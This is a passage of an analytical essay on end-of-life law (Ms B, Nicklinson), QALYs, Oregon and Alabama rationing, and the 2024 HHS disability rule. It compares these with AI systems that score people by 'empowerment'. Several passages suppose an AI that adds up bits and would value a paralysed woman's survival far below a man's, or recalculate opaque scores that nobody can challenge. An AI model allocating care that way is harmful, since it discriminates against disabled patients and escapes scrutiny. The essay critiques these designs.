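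A locked-in woman would find it harder than Ms B did to prove her competence. Under the legal test, a person must be able to understand and retain the relevant facts, and use them to reach a decision. Ms B gave evidence from her hospital bed for about an hour and a half. If the locked-in woman spelled out her evidence at half a word a minute, she would produce about 45 words in that time. She could instead answer more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions, but other people would have to choose them, and she would struggle to show how she had weighed the facts by answering only yes or no.

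Ms B's doctors differ from an AI in two ways that matter to the woman. The doctors acted out of attachment to Ms B and a training in saving lives, so another team without that history could take over, and a professor at a different hospital offered to do so. Copies of one AI with the same objective would all give the same answer. Ms B could also instruct a lawyer without the hospital's help, whereas the woman would need the AI's help to take it to court if it were the only thing that read her eye movements.

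### Tony Nicklinson

Tony Nicklinson had locked-in syndrome. Law Gazette's *Suicide* describes him as paralysed below the neck and unable to speak after a stroke. He wanted to die, as Ms B did, but he did not depend on a ventilator, so he could not die quickly by refusing one. He asked the court to declare that a doctor could lawfully end his life or help him to end it. Failing that, he asked it to declare that the law violated his right to respect for private life.

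Three High Court judges rejected Tony Nicklinson's claim in *Tony Nicklinson v Ministry of Justice* (2012), along with a related claim by another locked-in man, known as Martin. They called the cases deeply moving but held that ending a person's life at his request is murder, and that only Parliament could change this. Nicklinson died six days later, after refusing food and developing pneumonia.

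An AI that maximizes empowerment would have no reason to treat the two cases differently, since granting either request would reduce the person's score to 0. An AI that follows preferences would also see them as alike, because both people had a settled wish to die. The law distinguishes them because Ms B wanted people to stop doing something to her body, while Nicklinson wanted someone to do something to his. One of his judges, Mrs Justice Macur, acknowledged that cases like these may deepen unease about the distinction.

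A workable rule for an AI would be to treat every refusal as binding but require requests to meet other conditions, although many people find this distinction arbitrary. The rule would forbid the AI from operating on the locked-in woman against her will, without requiring it to do everything she asked.

Parliament has not changed the law since. AP's *Bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales fails* (2026) reports that a bill passed by the House of Commons ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026. It would not have covered Nicklinson, who faced the prospect of many more years of life. According to Bevan Brittan's *The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), the bill applied to people expected to live six months or less. The UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), a new attempt from June, is also only for the terminally ill.

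### How QALYs rank disabled patients

Far more often, a disabled person wants a treatment and someone else decides whether to pay for it. Many health systems compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a health weight from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). One way to find the weight is a time trade-off. If people say ten years with a condition are worth the same to them as four years in full health, the condition gets a weight of 0.4.

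Suppose a treatment costs $100,000 and adds ten years to a person's life. For an able-bodied man with a weight of 1, those years count as 10 QALYs, at $10,000 each. For a disabled woman with a weight of 0.4, they count as only 4 QALYs, at $25,000 each. An insurer that paid up to $20,000 per QALY would cover the treatment for him but not for her.

The result is worse if her weight is negative, like the scores of three of the four locked-in Swedes in the follow-up study. With a weight of −0.1, ten more years of life would count as −1 QALY, so an insurer that trusted the figure would refuse to extend her life even if the treatment were free.

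QALYs can also work in her favour. If a device raised her quality-of-life weight from 0.4 to 0.6 for ten years, she would gain 2 QALYs, while a man already in full health could gain none from any device. She is at a disadvantage when a treatment would save or prolong her life without removing the disability.

### Oregon, Alabama and the 2024 rule

Oregon tried to ration openly by covering fewer treatments under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so that it could cover more residents. Officials ranked 709 condition-treatment pairs and planned to pay for the first 587. The ranking drew on a telephone survey in which residents rated how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. This method is closely related to the QALY.

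In August 1992 the federal government refused Oregon permission to start the programme because the quality-of-life ratings reflected assumptions about disabled people's lives, which could breach the new Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the ratings from its method, won approval in 1993 and started the programme in 1994. The state still rationed care by a ranked list, so the federal objection was to the ratings and not to setting priorities.

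Alabama's 2010 emergency plan used no formula. It listed people with severe intellectual disabilities among those who might be poor candidates for a ventilator in a shortage. Disability groups complained in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and the state withdrew the plan within weeks. HHS found that many states' emergency plans relied on discriminatory scoring methods. Some excluded people with particular disabilities, and others gave patients worse scores for poor long-term survival prospects or for the amount of care they were likely to need. An AI that adds up bits would count both survival prospects and care needs, because a shorter life yields fewer bits and expensive care leaves less money for other people's care.

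The value assessment section of the 2024 federal rule bars organizations that receive HHS funding from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny someone a service or give them worse access to it. The rule doesn't ban the QALY. Researchers may still use it, and a state may use quality-of-life gains to help set the price of a drug. HHS declined to prohibit measures of those gains because they often benefit disabled people.

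Another section forbids doctors from denying a disabled person treatment because they believe that person's life is worth less. It also confirms that disabled people may decline treatment for any reason.

The section on value assessment is still in force, although other parts of the rule have been removed. Texas and four other states had asked a court to strike down the whole rule. The *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) records a September settlement between the states and the government that removes only the provisions on serving disabled people in the "most integrated setting". The disability organization AAPD (2026) reported that the judge approved it on 23 September. An HHS fact sheet updated in 2026 still lists the duty on value assessment. Under the settlement, the states can bring their remaining claims again.

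The lost provisions also affect whether people refuse treatment. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) notes that for nearly 50 years the federal government had favoured community life over institutions such as nursing homes. Ms B had feared ending up in a nursing home, and people are more likely to refuse a ventilator if accepting it means living in one.

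Some politicians want to go further than the rule. According to congress.wiki, a bill introduced in June 2025 would stop federal health programmes from using QALYs and similar scores to decide what they cover or how much they pay.

### The defence of QALYs

Health economists argue that money spent on one patient is not available for another. If an insurer pays more per QALY for some patients, other patients, whom nobody can identify, lose more health than the first group gains. The QALY at least counts a given improvement in health equally, whoever receives it.

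Some people who wrote to HHS in defence of the QALY argued that the obvious alternative, counting only years of life, would treat disabled people worse in many cases, because it gives no value to a device that improves a life without prolonging it. HHS agreed that this method gives such a device no value, but replied that nobody has to use that method, and that treating disabled people generously in one part of a calculation does not excuse discriminating against them in another. Others said the QALY was only one step in a decision, and HHS answered that a single step can still be discriminatory.

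Another commenter wanted the rule to refer to the value of life-extending treatments, because economists are not putting a value on people. That fairly describes the economists' purpose, but in the example the treatment and the ten years are the same for both patients, and only the woman's disability lowers the result.

If the public undervalues disabled lives, the natural remedy is to let disabled people set the weights, but one commenter warned that this might undervalue treatments. Suppose the public gives the woman's condition a weight of 0.4 and people who live with it give it 0.8. With their weight, ten more years of her life are worth 8 QALYs instead of 4, but a device that brought her to 0.9 would gain her only 1 QALY over ten years instead of 5. Patients who rated their lives highly would therefore have a stronger claim to be kept alive but a weaker claim to equipment. HHS took no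 position on how to set the weights.

Some alternatives separate the two claims. The best known is the equal value of life years gained. It gives every added year of life the same weight for everyone, and counts improvements in quality of life only during the years a patient would have lived anyway. The table uses a simple version in which each added year counts as 1.

| Treatment | QALYs | Years of life | Equal value of life years gained |
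|---|---|---|---|
| Adds ten years to the man's life | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds ten years to the woman's life, at a weight of 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Raises her weight to 0.6 for ten years she would have lived anyway | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds ten years to her life, at a weight of 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The third measure removes her disadvantage and still counts the device's benefit. But as the last row shows, a treatment that both saved her and improved her added years would score no higher than one that only saved her, so a company would have no reason to develop the better one. A newer measure, health years in total, counts the improvement in those years separately, which would bring the last row to 12. Under any such measure, spending more of a fixed budget to prolong her life still leaves less for everyone else.

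### Health weights and empowerment scores

An AI that allocated care by empowerment would repeat the QALY's main fault if it used the scores in the same way. The next table shows how much an extra year of the locked-in woman's life would count compared with an extra year of an able-bodied man's. It assumes that death scores 0 and the inequality-averse rule has its usual settings.

| Measure | Her extra year as a share of his |
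|---|---|
| QALY, with weights of 0.4 and 1 | 40% |
| Equal value of life years gained | 100% |
| Adding up bits, if she has 1 and he has 10 | 10% |
| Adding up bits, if she has 12 and he has 600 | 2% |
| Inequality-averse rule, if she has 1 and he has 10 | 50% |
| Inequality-averse rule, if she has 12 and he has 600 | Almost 100% |

Under the inequality-averse rule, she would get an eye tracker before the man got anything. Yet if she had only 1 bit, prolonging her life would count half as much as prolonging his, because she has less power to lose by dying. With 12 bits, prolonging her life counts almost as much as prolonging his, since the rule gives little weight to anything beyond the first few bits. QALYs also favour her for equipment and him for survival. For a person in the completely locked-in state, every empowerment figure in the table would be 0.

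A US hospital that rationed ventilators by adding up patients' empowerment in bits would seem to break the 2024 rule, because paralysis would directly lower the value it gave to a patient's survival. HHS says the law already covers discrimination through algorithms and artificial intelligence, but that the department needs more information before it can set detailed requirements.

QALY weights and empowerment scores have different flaws. QALY weights come from how people say they would value living with a condition, so they can include prejudice, fear or a failure to imagine adapting. Empowerment comes from a model of a person's possible actions and their results. Other people's pity can't lower the woman's score, and if empowerment is measured as channel capacity, her score can never fall below 0, so the AI would never count her survival as a loss. But her own opinion can't raise the score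 either, and it doesn't reflect happiness or severe pain, as a QALY weight can.

QALY weights and empowerment scores also have to be corrected in different ways. Officials who doubt a QALY weight can ask more people, including people with the condition, and argue about whose answers to use. Checking an empowerment score requires inspecting the model to see whether it detects a person's eye movements and which outcomes it lists. Oregon's residents could read the state's list, and disability groups could quote Alabama's public plan in a complaint. A score that an AI recalculates every few seconds would be much harder to challenge unless its designers had to publish how it worked.
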